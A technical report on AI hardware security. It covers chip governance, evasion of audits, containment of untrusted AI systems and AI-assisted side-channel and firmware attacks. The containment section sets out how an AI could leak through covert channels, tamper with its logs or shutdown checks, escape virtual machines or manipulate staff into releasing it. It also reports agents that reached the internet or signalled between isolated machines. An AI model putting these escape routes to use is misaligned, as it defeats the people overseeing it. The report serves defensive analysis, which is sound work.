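For chip governance, how much work it takes to break 10,000 more chips matters more than whether someone can break one. Ansari argues that even states could not plausibly edit the circuits of thousands of chips one by one, because each chip would need time in a specialized laboratory.

That argument is convincing for laboratory work but less so for a voltage glitch. Suppose a technician needed eight hours to modify each chip. Modifying 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours, or about a year's work for 40 people. At $100,000 per person, the labor would cost $4 million, while the chips themselves would cost $300 million at $30,000 each. The owner would also lose some chips to accidents and might have to repeat the glitch whenever a chip restarted. Still, if the attack can be made routine,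 as one on the Xbox 360 was, a large owner might be able to afford it.

Copying a key can be far cheaper per chip, but the number of chips one key can cover depends on the surrounding system. Suppose a regulator expects one report from each of 10,000 registered GPUs, and each GPU has its own key. A key from one GPU can falsify only that GPU's report, so an owner who wants to hide 100 GPUs needs the keys from all 100.

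In a system that does not identify individual chips, such as early SGX, an attacker can use one stolen key to pass off any number of fake machines as genuine. A stolen host processor key can do more damage than a stolen GPU key if the regulator relies on the host to report on all the GPUs attached to it. The theft of the key a manufacturer uses to certify its chips would be worst, because the thief could then certify chips that do not exist.

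| What the owner has | Reports the owner can falsify | What an inspector might find |
|---|---|---|
| A modified chip | Those of that chip | Added parts, damage or altered circuits |
| A key copied from one GPU | Those of that GPU | Reports in its name from two places |
| A key copied from a host processor | Those of the host, and of GPUs the regulator checks only through it | Fewer or different GPUs than the reports describe |
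| The manufacturer's certifying key | Those of any chip, real or invented | Reports from chips missing from the register or the building |

Governance proposals should therefore give every chip its own key, list the keys in a register and avoid relying on what the host reports about the GPUs. These measures cost little compared with a sealed enclosure. They make a stolen key less useful to an attacker, but they don't make it harder to steal.

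### Tamper evidence and inspections

Ansari concludes that governance chips need to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, but do not have to be tamperproof. The precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and tracks declared material but does not physically stop a country from diverting it.

Ansari sets standards for three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack firmware and software. Well-funded non-state groups could also use power analysis and voltage glitches. For both, cheating has to cost more than complying. States could edit circuits in a laboratory or insert a backdoor during manufacture, so for them the aim is for inspectors to detect the tampering.

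The boundary between the first two groups is already out of date. The glitch attack on AMD's security processor and the memory-bus interposers needed only cheap equipment, so a company with a few good engineers could try physical attacks too. A standard that covers only software attacks is likely to fail against companies.

Inspections make tamper evidence practical because inspectors need to examine only a sample. Suppose the owner of 10,000 chips has modified 100 of them. An inspector who picks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one modified chip:

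1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

where 0.97 is the chance that any particular chip escapes selection. If the owner has modified only 10, the same sample catches one about 26 percent of the time. Inspecting 300 chips at random is manageable, and the owner cannot know which to prepare.

The calculation assumes that an inspector recognizes a modified chip on sight, which is the weakest part of the argument. Some modifications are visible only if the inspector cuts the chip open, which destroys it. Ansari reports that Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to regular data center inspections, but that Brundage and colleagues think the highest level of checking, which includes destructive tests, is not yet feasible. Inspectors can realistically look for a swapped cable or an added circuit board, but they may not be able to look for a small change inside the chip.

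Tamper evidence also does little against copied keys. An owner could extract a key from a machine outside the inspected building, or remove an interposer after using it, and the inspector would still find 10,000 intact chips. The inspector would have to compare the chips in the building with the register and with the reports attributed to them. Inspections and signed reports therefore work better together, because an owner who falsifies the reports also has to keep the physical evidence consistent with them.

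### Computing power that no report mentions

A chip's owner may be able to mislead an auditor without tampering with anything. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that an attestation report covers one confidential virtual machine. The operator's hypervisor could start a second one, with a different model or no monitoring, and the first machine's report would not reveal it. Every report the auditor received would be genuine, but none would cover the second machine.

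The post gives an example of how little computing an owner would have to hide. The owner of a data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, diverts 1 percent of them. MIRI's proposed treaty has a strict limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a model.

hidden speed: 100 chips × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

time to the limit: 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

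Real training rarely uses a chip's full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the hidden chips would need about 289 days to reach the limit, so an auditor would still have less than a year. To keep hidden training below the limit for a whole year, even at full speed, the auditor would have to account for all but about 32 of the 10,000 chips, or 99.7 percent of the computing.

The owner could also split the work across ten data centers that each hid 10 chips. The total speed would be the same, but each site would be hiding only 0.1 percent of its capacity, and an auditor who checked each one separately could find an acceptably small discrepancy every time. Slow connections between sites used to make splitting up training unattractive, but Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

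Several kinds of evidence could help auditors check the work that a chip's owner declares. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared work with the building's electricity use and network traffic, and repeating randomly chosen calculations to see whether the declared results are right. To detect whether a chip has been secretly switched to another model, an auditor could also ask it, without warning, for a quick calculation that it can finish in time only if a particular model is already in its memory.

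None of these is precise enough on its own. A power meter would have to detect a 1 percent discrepancy in a building whose consumption changes with the workload and the weather. Surprise questions are more promising, because the owner must answer each one correctly while the hidden work continues, but they interrupt the chip's legitimate work. Gloria Z lists complete accounting among the problems with no settled design.

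A counter or off-switch built into the chip would help most here, because it would cover everything the chip does, whichever virtual machine is running. This is the strongest reason for putting governance functions in the chip instead of relying on today's enclaves, which attest to one program at a time.

### Who can check the chip maker

Gloria Z nevertheless considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. An outsider can check a program by compiling its source code but has no comparable way to check a chip. The chip's design is usually secret, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the factory followed it.

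The keys require even more trust, because the manufacturer could certify keys for chips that do not exist, without anyone having to attack the hardware. It could do this willingly or because a government ordered it to.

How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. When the US government tracks American chips abroad, it can reasonably rely on an American company's keys. Under a treaty, a Chinese inspector would have to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA about data centers in the United States. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country is probably unacceptable. A buyer in China would instead worry that an American chip contains an undisclosed off-switch.

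Open designs would help. OpenTitan, a root of trust whose design anyone can inspect, is already in some Chromebooks, and Petrie and colleagues recommend it or a similar design, Caliptra, for their sealed processor. But an open design does not prove that the chip in the server matches it, so inspectors would also have to cut open a sample of chips and compare them with the published design.

Another idea is to derive each chip's identity from random variations in its silicon, which nobody can copy, instead of from a key that the manufacturer installs. Gloria Z thinks this would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. The manufacturer could then not keep a copy of the key, but someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips. If several countries kept that register jointly, no single one could add false entries unnoticed.

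### Caution about enforcement

Lennart Heim, a leading researcher on governing AI through computing power, supports the general approach but urges caution about how far to take it. Ansari quotes a warning from Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties", and their concern that central control over computing could entrench existing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

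Some of the technical case for this caution is out of date. Heim and colleagues judged that enclaves could not yet verify the details of a customer's work without someone seeing the code or data. Ansari partly supports this by saying that GPU enclaves cannot span several GPUs, but enclaves on Hopper and Blackwell chips can do so within a server. However, training a leading model still takes thousands of chips across many servers, and the attacks since 2024 have weakened the case for trusting enclaves of any size.

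The political problem is harder to solve with better engineering. If one government can switch off chips around the world, every country that imports them depends on that government's goodwill. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. This would limit abuse by any single member, but if the rule required unanimity, one government could shut down everyone's chips by failing to respond. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out what should happen then.

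Reports and off-switches carry different risks, which is a good reason to introduce them separately. A falsified usage report gives the regulator wrong information that an inspection might correct, but an off-switch that fails or is abused stops legitimate computing. Starting with reports would also expose the signing keys, counters and registers to real attacks before anyone relied on them to shut chips down. An accurate register and surprise inspections are useful even if the owner breaks the chips' security, and neither requires new hardware.

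Counting operations securely on the chip will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If development began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, a treaty would have to rely mainly on inspectors, power meters and records of who bought the chips.

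## Containment: when the untrusted party is the program inside

An owner attacking an AI chip works from outside, with tools and plenty of time. An AI system that its own developer does not trust has no tools and no rights over the server, but the developer has already put it on the processor and given it work to do. Computer scientists described the general problem of containing an untrusted program decades before anyone sold an enclave, and treated it as separate from keeping data secret.

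### Confinement and confidentiality

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer worries that the program will pass the data to the program's owner. Rules about who may read the data do not help, because the program needs the data to do its job. Lampson called preventing this kind of leak the confinement problem. Unlike confidentiality, which means keeping others from looking in, confinement requires stopping the program from sending anything out.

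A program can leave data in storage, such as a temporary file, that another program reads later. It can also encode a message in a legitimate output. Lampson's example was the amount charged on the bill for the service. Finally, it can use a covert channel, an effect that nobody intended to carry information. For instance, a program can alternate between calculating and using the disk, and another program on the same computer can detect the changes in speed.

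Noise slows a covert channel but does not close it. Suppose the receiving program reads each signal correctly only 60 percent of the time, a little better than a coin toss. If the sender repeats every bit 101 times and the receiver takes the majority, about 98 percent of the bits arrive correctly, at about a hundredth of the original speed.

Forbidding the program from calling any other program, including the operating system, would certainly contain it, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical". The alternative was a trusted operating system that controls every effect the program has on the rest of the computer, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk accesses. A customer who finds the overhead too high can accept some leakage and limit its rate, as RAND suggests for model weights. Lampson also pointed out that leaks usually leave no sign, unlike poor work,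 which shows in the program's results.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. Their container must stop messages and also prevent the AI system from altering the logs of its own behavior, removing the automatic checks that would shut it down, or rewriting firmware and so leaving something behind for the next test. Experiments on the same hardware must not be able to communicate with each other.

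Babcock and colleagues also point out that developers learn what an AI system can do mainly by testing it, so the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Developers therefore have to choose a container before they know how capable the system is.

### What an enclave does for the program inside it

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA built their enclaves for confidentiality. The enclaves don't restrict what the program inside sends over its own network connection. *Erebor*, by Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, points out that confidential virtual machines fail to protect data when the software inside them deliberately discloses it.

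A few research designs also confine the program inside the enclave. In *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), one party supplies secret training code and others supply private data. Nobody may inspect the code, so the data's owners cannot check whether it would leak their data. An enclave protects both sides from the cloud provider, and a sandbox within it restricts where the training code can send data. *Erebor* also places a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine, with a monitor that limits both ordinary and covert outputs. *Erebor* reports that this slowed realistic workloads, including running a language model, by 4.5 to 13.2 percent. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same danger in large-scale work such as training language models.

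These designs show that confinement is possible within an enclave, but the sandbox provides the confinement, and a developer could use a sandbox without an enclave. The enclave is useful because it protects the contained model's weights from theft.

Any connection that the sandbox permits also needs its own protection. According to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), AI agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems reached the internet in May 2026 through the only outward connection they were allowed to use. Memory encryption would not have stopped them, because they did not need to read protected memory.

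An enclave can also make supervision harder, because it shuts out the administrator, who may be the person who should notice an AI system misbehaving. Attestation only partly makes up for this, since it covers only the software the enclave starts with. *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) describes a common arrangement in which a customer checks the attestation report for a public program and then sends that program confidential code over an encrypted connection. An overseer who reads the same report learns nothing about the confidential code.

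A developer can put monitoring software inside the enclave and have it report to staff outside. The monitor must have more control over the virtual machine than the AI system has, or the system could falsify the reports. The operator can still switch an enclave off at any time, but has less information for deciding when.

### What carries over from the enclave breaks

In most attacks on enclaves, researchers acted as a malicious host and read the secrets of a program inside. These attacks do not count as escapes because they did not show that a program inside an enclave could take over the host.

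The evidence about the hardware carries over. Programs on one processor share caches, prediction circuits and a power supply, whether or not any of them runs in an enclave. Foreshadow and AMD's corrected statement about Zen 5 showed that a vendor's own account of this hardware can be wrong. *Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which presents another sandbox for confidential virtual machines, assumes that the hardware works as its official documentation describes. This assumption is normal in such research, but it is the one that has failed most often.

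Some of these breaks, such as VMScape and the flaws Intel found while investigating Foreshadow, do matter for containment because they let a program in a virtual machine read data from its host. Reading data alone would not let an AI system change anything outside the virtual machine. But the data can include passwords and keys, which might allow the system to log in elsewhere as an authorized user.

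Sending a secret through a covert channel is easier than stealing one, because the sender cooperates. PLATYPUS used the processor's energy meter to steal a 128-bit key from an enclave. Two cooperating programs could have used the same meter to pass along a key of that size in about seven seconds, roughly 14,000 times faster. A vendor may therefore reasonably dismiss a leak as too slow to steal secrets even though two cooperating programs could easily use it to communicate.

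Designers of virtual machines make similar promises about isolation. Anthropic's documentation for building AI agents rates the isolation strength of virtual machines as "Excellent (with correct setup)". Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm told an AI model to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded, although the firm had started the agent outside the virtual machine. OpenAI's test agents, isolated in separate virtual machines, exchanged signals through shared hardware. However, 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) notes that most of the tests had given the agents a direction or a protocol.

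Both results show what an AI system can do when asked, not what it would choose to do. Ability is the more useful measure for judging a container because the developer cannot yet be sure of the system's intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, still lists sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research. Sandboxing is sensible as one layer of several, but a developer should not treat a virtual machine as equivalent to a separate computer.

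### Shared machines, dedicated machines and disconnected facilities

A developer can reduce what the AI system shares with everything else. On a shared machine, the AI system runs on the same server as other people's programs or other experiments. A dedicated machine runs only one AI system and the software needed to manage it, but is still connected to a network. A disconnected facility contains only dedicated machines and has no network link to the outside.

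| Published break | Shared machine | Dedicated machine | Disconnected facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data across a boundary (Foreshadow, Downfall, VMScape) | Other users' data and the host's secrets are at risk | Only the host's secrets are at risk | Only the host's secrets are at risk, and they open nothing outside the building |
| Signaling through shared parts (PLATYPUS's energy meter) | Any cooperating program on the server can receive the signal | No program is there to receive it | No program is there to receive it, though radio signals might reach a listener outside |
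| Escape from a virtual machine (Trail of Bits' test) | Opens the host, other users' machines and the network | Opens the host and the network | Opens the host and the internal network |
| Attacks through firmware or the hypervisor (Fabricked, Mior, BadFuse) | Require control of the host first | Require control of the host first | Require control of the host first |
| Added hardware (interposers, voltage glitches) | Requires someone at the machine | Requires someone at the machine | Requires someone inside the guarded building |

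Moving the AI system to a dedicated machine removes the most breaks for the least effort, because it leaves the system no other programs to attack or send signals to. The developer doesn't have to find every covert channel in the processor or wait for the vendor to patch them. However, the machine is still shared if it runs two copies of the same AI system, or if it runs two experiments one after the other and the first can leave something in the firmware.

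The cost of physical separation depends on which part of the AI system the developer wants to separate. A large model can occupy all the GPUs in a server, so giving it the whole server wastes little. But an AI agent also writes and runs programs, usually in a small virtual machine on an ordinary processor. A company that runs thousands of these virtual machines at once would need thousands of servers to keep them apart, most of them nearly idle. As a compromise, it could let tasks share a server only if they may freely share information.

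A dedicated machine does little to contain an AI system that escapes into the host, because the host still has a network connection. In a disconnected facility, the system might take over every computer and still have no direct way to copy itself elsewhere. Disconnection matters more as AI systems become better at finding flaws in software.

### Attacks that need hands

An AI system would need a human accomplice, or a robot it controls, to solder an interposer to a memory module or attach wires to a motherboard. With DDRop, the accomplice would need only one short visit. A data center that uses robots for repairs would have to keep the robots' controls on a separate network.

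The low price of interposers matters less for containment than for weight theft or chip governance. An accomplice who can open the server to install one could more easily connect a network cable or carry out a disk. The developer's main concern should therefore be whether the system could recruit such a person.

Babcock and colleagues consider people quite vulnerable to manipulation. They cite a role-playing experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI system, persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to release it, even though they stood to lose money by agreeing. Others repeated the result. A game among a few people does not show how often persuasion would work on trained staff, but it is a reason to require two people for any physical change, as the SL5 draft does. People can also help an AI system without meaning to, for example by restarting a computer it has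 crashed.

### What physical separation cannot solve

Physical separation is attractive because it depends on very little. Two computers that share no chip have no common cache to signal through, even if researchers find another processor flaw like Foreshadow. Plans for protecting weights already include many of the necessary measures. Babcock and colleagues warned that a disconnected AI system could send radio signals by adjusting its calculations, and that shielding against this was mainly a military technology. The SL5 draft now includes such shielding around racks that process weights, which helps block both leaks of the weights and signals the AI sends deliberately.

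Disconnection leaves several of Babcock and colleagues' requirements unmet, including keeping the logs accurate and restoring the hardware to a clean state after a test. It also makes ordinary maintenance harder, because staff have to bring in replacement parts and software patches, and the patches may arrive late. Babcock and colleagues expected that developers might create unintended connections to get around technical problems.

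An AI system's outputs are harder to cut off than its cables, because a system without outputs is useless. One proposal would limit the system to a small number of multiple-choice answers. Each choice among four options carries two bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take 128 answers. Babcock and colleagues accept that this would be effective against a system that tries to persuade people to release it, but say it would make the system much less useful. Richer outputs carry more risk. An image could hide a message or exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. If the output is software, users will run it outside the facility with whatever access they give it, so their safety will depend on how well they review the code.

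Babcock and colleagues call containment "heavy" when it severely hinders an AI system's development or use, and competition makes heavy containment hard to sustain. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving its model enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. Anthropic argues that companies give up more by not deploying agents as the agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, which favors adoption if the products can be made safe. For the same reason, companies are unlikely to keep their most useful systems in sealed buildings permanently.

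Strict separation is more realistic during training and early tests, when the developer knows least about the system and may need only measurements from it. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended internet access for its leading models during training in October 2026, after a series of incidents. The models now practice searching and browsing on stored copies of web pages. But the computers still have some outside connections, which OpenAI says it needs to collect performance data, keep logs and manage authentication (APPSO, *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话*, 2026). Some of those connections serve the staff who supervise the system, so a developer who cut them would have to move the supervisors and their equipment into the building with the computers.

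## Whether AI-assisted attackers change the picture

Attacks on enclaves have so far depended on a small number of experts. Nine researchers developed DDRop, for example, and academic teams found most of the other breaks. AI could let more people attempt such attacks, or help the same experts work faster. An attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack and analyze the resulting measurements. A physical attack also requires someone to handle equipment at the machine. In research from 2026, AI did useful work on the first three tasks, though mostly against easier targets than an enclave. There is very little evidence on whether AI can help someone handle the equipment.

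### Three studies of AI and side channels

*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write working versions of known processor attacks. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents work out how a processor behaves from measurements alone. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI to search for side channels on iPhones.

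| Study | Models | Target | Main result | New flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipta and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder | Sample programs known to be vulnerable | Up to 100% success for Spectre and 80% for Prime+Probe | None |
| Lyu and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Two commercial RISC-V chips and a simulated one | 81.3% and 83.0% of answers correct where the researchers could check them | None |
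| Xu and colleagues | A language model, plus a general-purpose model for classifying data | iPhones | Identified the open app among 100 with 98.1% accuracy | 39 new ways to measure a phone's activity |

A published processor attack rarely works unchanged on a different chip because the timings and cache layout differ, so an expert normally has to adapt it by hand. Dipta and colleagues wanted to automate this work so that defenders could test their own machines. They chose the form of Spectre in which the processor runs past a program's check, and Prime+Probe, an older attack that reveals which parts of a cache another program has used. Their system produced one working attack in under four minutes for $1.25.

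The system gave the models expert notes that it had prepared by comparing their failed attempts with working attacks. In a test on an Arm processor, a run counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the secret data. Qwen3-Coder failed all ten times without the notes, even though it could run its code and measure the results. With the notes it succeeded five times, and the complete system succeeded seven times.

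When it failed without notes, the model often blamed the processor's protections or background noise when its own code was wrong. A person who could not recognize the mistake would probably have given up too. These models therefore reduced the work for someone who already had a correct example, but they did not replace the expert.

That conclusion may not hold for newer models. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the other two from mid-2025, so the zero percent result is a poor guide to what a leading model can do alone in late 2026. The 100 percent result is also limited, because recovering data from a sample program is much easier than taking a key from a patched server.

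### Working out what the measurements mean

Whether a Spectre attack works on a particular chip depends on details that the manufacturer may not publish, such as how the chip predicts branches and when it discards old predictions. Researchers find these out by running test programs and interpreting the timings. Lyu and colleagues wrote 26 questions about such details for chips that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

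The researchers had reliable answers to 16 of the questions for the XuanTie C910, a commercial chip whose design is partly public. The agents tried each question five times and were right in 65 of 80 attempts. On the simulated chip, where the researchers could change the internal settings and hide them from the agents, the agents were right in 83 of 100 attempts.

The agents answered 15 of the 16 C910 questions correctly at least once, and all 20 questions on the simulated chip. These figures are higher than the others but matter less in practice, because someone studying an unfamiliar chip has no answer key and cannot tell from five conflicting attempts which one to believe. Lyu and colleagues also noticed that their agents sometimes settled on an explanation without making the comparisons needed to rule out others, so they added an automatic check for this.

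The result shows that a relatively small model can do much of the routine measurement work that used to take a specialist. None of this work involved finding a flaw, and the result does not show how well the agents would do on an Intel or AMD server processor.

Xu and colleagues did find new leaks. Their system read documentation for Apple's iOS, proposed ways an ordinary app might observe other activity on the phone, and discarded proposals that failed a test. This yielded 39 previously unreported measurements. Even without any channel known from earlier work, the researchers could identify the open app with 95.0 percent accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 90.1 percent accuracy.

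Apple received a report of the leaks in January 2026. Most of the tests used older versions of iOS, but a smaller test on iOS 26.4.2 still identified websites with 96.5 percent accuracy and apps with 82.0 percent.

The study also shows how an attacker can use less data. An attacker who trains a classifier to distinguish 1,000 activities, using 1,000 recordings of each, needs a million recordings for a single side channel. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this work by using a model that had already learned to classify data in general and needed only a few examples of each activity.

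However, they looked only at information that iOS provides to apps. They excluded power use, electromagnetic signals and direct measurements of the processor's internals, which they say would require different measurements and different ways of handling noise. Identifying an app is also much easier than recovering a key, since an attacker can recognize an open app from a rough pattern but must get every bit of a key right.

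### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

The best evidence that AI can find serious flaws close to the hardware comes from EDK II, the open-source code on which most server makers base their startup firmware. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic separately found a flaw there that dated from April 2008. The flaw is a programming mistake, not a fault in a chip, but it affects software that runs before the operating system.

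The mistake is in the code that lets a machine start over a network instead of from its own disk. According to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), data centers routinely use this feature to install and recover servers, and many servers try it first when switched on. An attacker who can reach the server over the network at that moment can overflow part of its memory without a password.

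At a minimum, this stops the server from starting. An attacker who also knows the exact firmware build can run their own code before the operating system loads, early enough to bypass Secure Boot, which is meant to block unapproved software at startup. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's researchers confirmed this in a laboratory by starting an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot switched on. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

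| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Google's firmware security team finds the flaw with a review system built on its Gemini models |
| Early September 2026 | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it independently |
| September 2026 | AMI, a firmware supplier, publishes a proposed fix that describes the flaw |
| October 15, 2026 | EDK II adopts the fix |
| October 22, 2026 | TianoCore publishes a security advisory |
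| November 11–13, 2026 | Dates of the fixed firmware for several of HPE's server lines |

*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that maintainers missed the mistake through four revisions of the code, as did the security auditors and automated testing projects that examined it. Anthropic's model worked from the source code alone, without a crash report showing where to look. Google's system checked its own candidate findings before passing them to an engineer, and people then built the laboratory attack.

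Still, this was a relatively easy place to find a flaw. The Hacker News reports that the package containing the code had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and that researchers had published nine other flaws in it in January 2024. The source code is also public, unlike Intel's microcode or the read-only code in AMD's security processor. The case is strong evidence that AI can find flaws in open firmware, but weaker evidence that it can find them in the secret parts of a chip.

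### The wait for a fix

A fix to EDK II has to pass from the open-source project to chip makers, firmware developers and server makers before customers can install it, according to 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that critical fixes of this kind take 6 to 12 months or more.

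Counting from October 15, many servers will not have the fix until between April and October 2027, 11 to 17 months after Google found the flaw. Some may never get it. Supermicro, for example, offers fixed firmware for many of its older boards only on request.

The two discoveries were about four months apart. If a hostile group had used a comparable model in the same period, it could have found the flaw well before most servers were repaired. One case can't show how often this will happen, and ThreatRoundup found no reports of real attacks using the flaw by early December. But attackers no longer have to discover the flaw themselves, because the fix is public. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that Google and Anthropic had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027, and that AMI's proposed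 fix revealed it.

The delay is worst for ordinary servers, which rely on their startup firmware to check everything that loads afterward. Antivirus software in the operating system starts too late to see what ran before it. The attacker's code runs only once, but according to the Ars Technica report it can install other software that runs at every startup. Operators waiting for new firmware can turn off network startup on machines that don't need it and isolate the network used for installing servers. Red Hat told customers that machines starting from a local disk, or already running, are not exposed in this way.

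Enclaves should fare better against this flaw. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand malicious startup firmware on the host, which was sensible given the flaw's age. But a confidential virtual machine has its own startup firmware, which usually comes from the cloud provider and is often built from EDK II too. Updating the physical server does not replace it. The customer needs the provider to supply a corrected version, and the key broker then has to stop accepting the old version's measurement. Otherwise, the broker could release a model's key to a virtual machine with outdated firmware on the basis of a correct attestation report.

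### Less time to keep a flaw secret

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and wait before publishing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would cut this wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time. ThreatRoundup reports that EDK II's maintainers now make a similar argument.

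Two groups had already found the Foreshadow vulnerability independently, without help from language models. AI assistance may change how often this happens in hardware security, and whether the second finder would tell the vendor.

A 30-day limit would be very short for most flaws in this field. Intel had about seven months to prepare for Foreshadow and a year for PLATYPUS. Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard, and says it will agree on a schedule with the vendor. Processor and firmware flaws would often seem to qualify. The exception is reasonable, but others could still find the flaw during a long repair.

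Software maintainers are already struggling to keep up. Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models (Anthropic, 2026) shows that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 percent. The true share is probably higher, because projects sometimes fix a flaw without telling whoever reported it, and some of the reports were recent. Maintainers can often fix software flaws like these by publishing a new version, but a firmware fix has to be rebuilt and tested for each server model, and some hardware flaws can't be fixed.

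### Getting control of the server

Many attacks on enclaves require the attacker to control the server's hypervisor before they can exploit the hardware flaw. This requirement protects a company only as long as the hypervisor is difficult to take over, and AI models are quickly getting better at breaking into computers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures this skill by having models attack simulated company networks. These tests do not measure the ability to attack hardware, because the models do not have to read a secret out of an enclave, interpret power measurements, make a chip malfunction or handle any equipment. A model could do well in them without being able to carry out SKYFALL or Plundervolt, and one that did badly could still be useful to a hardware specialist who already had access to the server.

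To steal model weights from an enclave, a remote thief needs both a way into the host and a flaw in the enclave, so skill at breaking into networks still matters. If AI makes it much easier to get into the host, the enclave has to stop more attackers. A company should therefore be cautious about treating a flaw as minor just because exploiting it requires administrator rights.

### Work that still needs hands

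Physical attacks will probably remain the work of specialists for some time. A language model can explain how to use an oscilloscope, but a person still has to get into the building, open the server and install a device without breaking anything. None of the three side-channel studies tested AI on a physical attack, and even their software experiments needed careful adjustment to the particular chip.

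The trend in the other tasks weakens this argument but doesn't overturn it. Parts for an interposer now cost less than $200, and much of the remaining work happens at a desk, where researchers study how a chip behaves, write programs and interpret recordings. Some of the work at the machine is already automated, as in DDRop and the 2021 attack on AMD's security processor. If AI takes over more of the desk work, the person at the machine may not need to understand the attack.

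How much money this saves depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the physical work. Suppose developing an attack takes nine researchers a year and costs $900,000, or $100,000 each. In the earlier example of chip governance, modifying 10,000 chips by hand cost $4 million in labor. Even if AI did all of the research for free, the total would fall only from $4.9 million to $4 million, or by 18 percent. For an attack that copies one widely useful key from one machine, research is almost the entire cost, so free AI research would cut the total to nearly nothing.

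AI may therefore help the owner of governed chips more than it helps an outside thief who wants to attack a server physically. The owner already has the hardware, the building and the time to practice, and mainly lacks expertise. The thief also has to get past the guards, and the three studies don't cover whether AI can help with that. This is another reason to give each chip its own key, so that an attacker who has solved the research problem still has to repeat the physical work on every chip.

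Nobody has published a careful test of whether current AI models help people carry out the physical work of an attack, so the evidence could change quickly. Such a test would compare people of similar skill working on practice hardware with and without AI. Until someone runs one, any claim that AI makes physical attacks easy or that it cannot help is a guess.

### Using AI to check firmware and chips

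Defenders can use the same abilities, and in the EDK II case they did so first. Anthropic's model wrote a fix, versions of it for older releases, tests, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked this work before sending the fix to the maintainers. Anthropic also offers free periodic scans to the maintainers of important open-source projects. These scans are less useful for code with no maintainer, since someone still has to read the reports and accept the fixes.

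AI can also help test whether a repair works. Lyu and colleagues cite research by Gerlach and others, which found that Spectre defenses on RISC-V chips have to be tested on each processor design. In 2018 the RISC-V Foundation said that no RISC-V chip announced by then was vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown. Gerlach and colleagues later demonstrated Spectre attacks on the C910 and the SiFive P550, the two commercial chips in the ProcReverser study.

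After an update, a cloud provider could run automated tests on every type of server it owns instead of relying on the manufacturer's statement. At a dollar or two per test, the provider could easily afford this. But a failed attack does not prove that a server is safe, particularly if the AI system tends to blame its own mistakes on the server's protections. Testing only for known leaks could also miss others, because Xu and colleagues' app could identify most activities without using any known leak.

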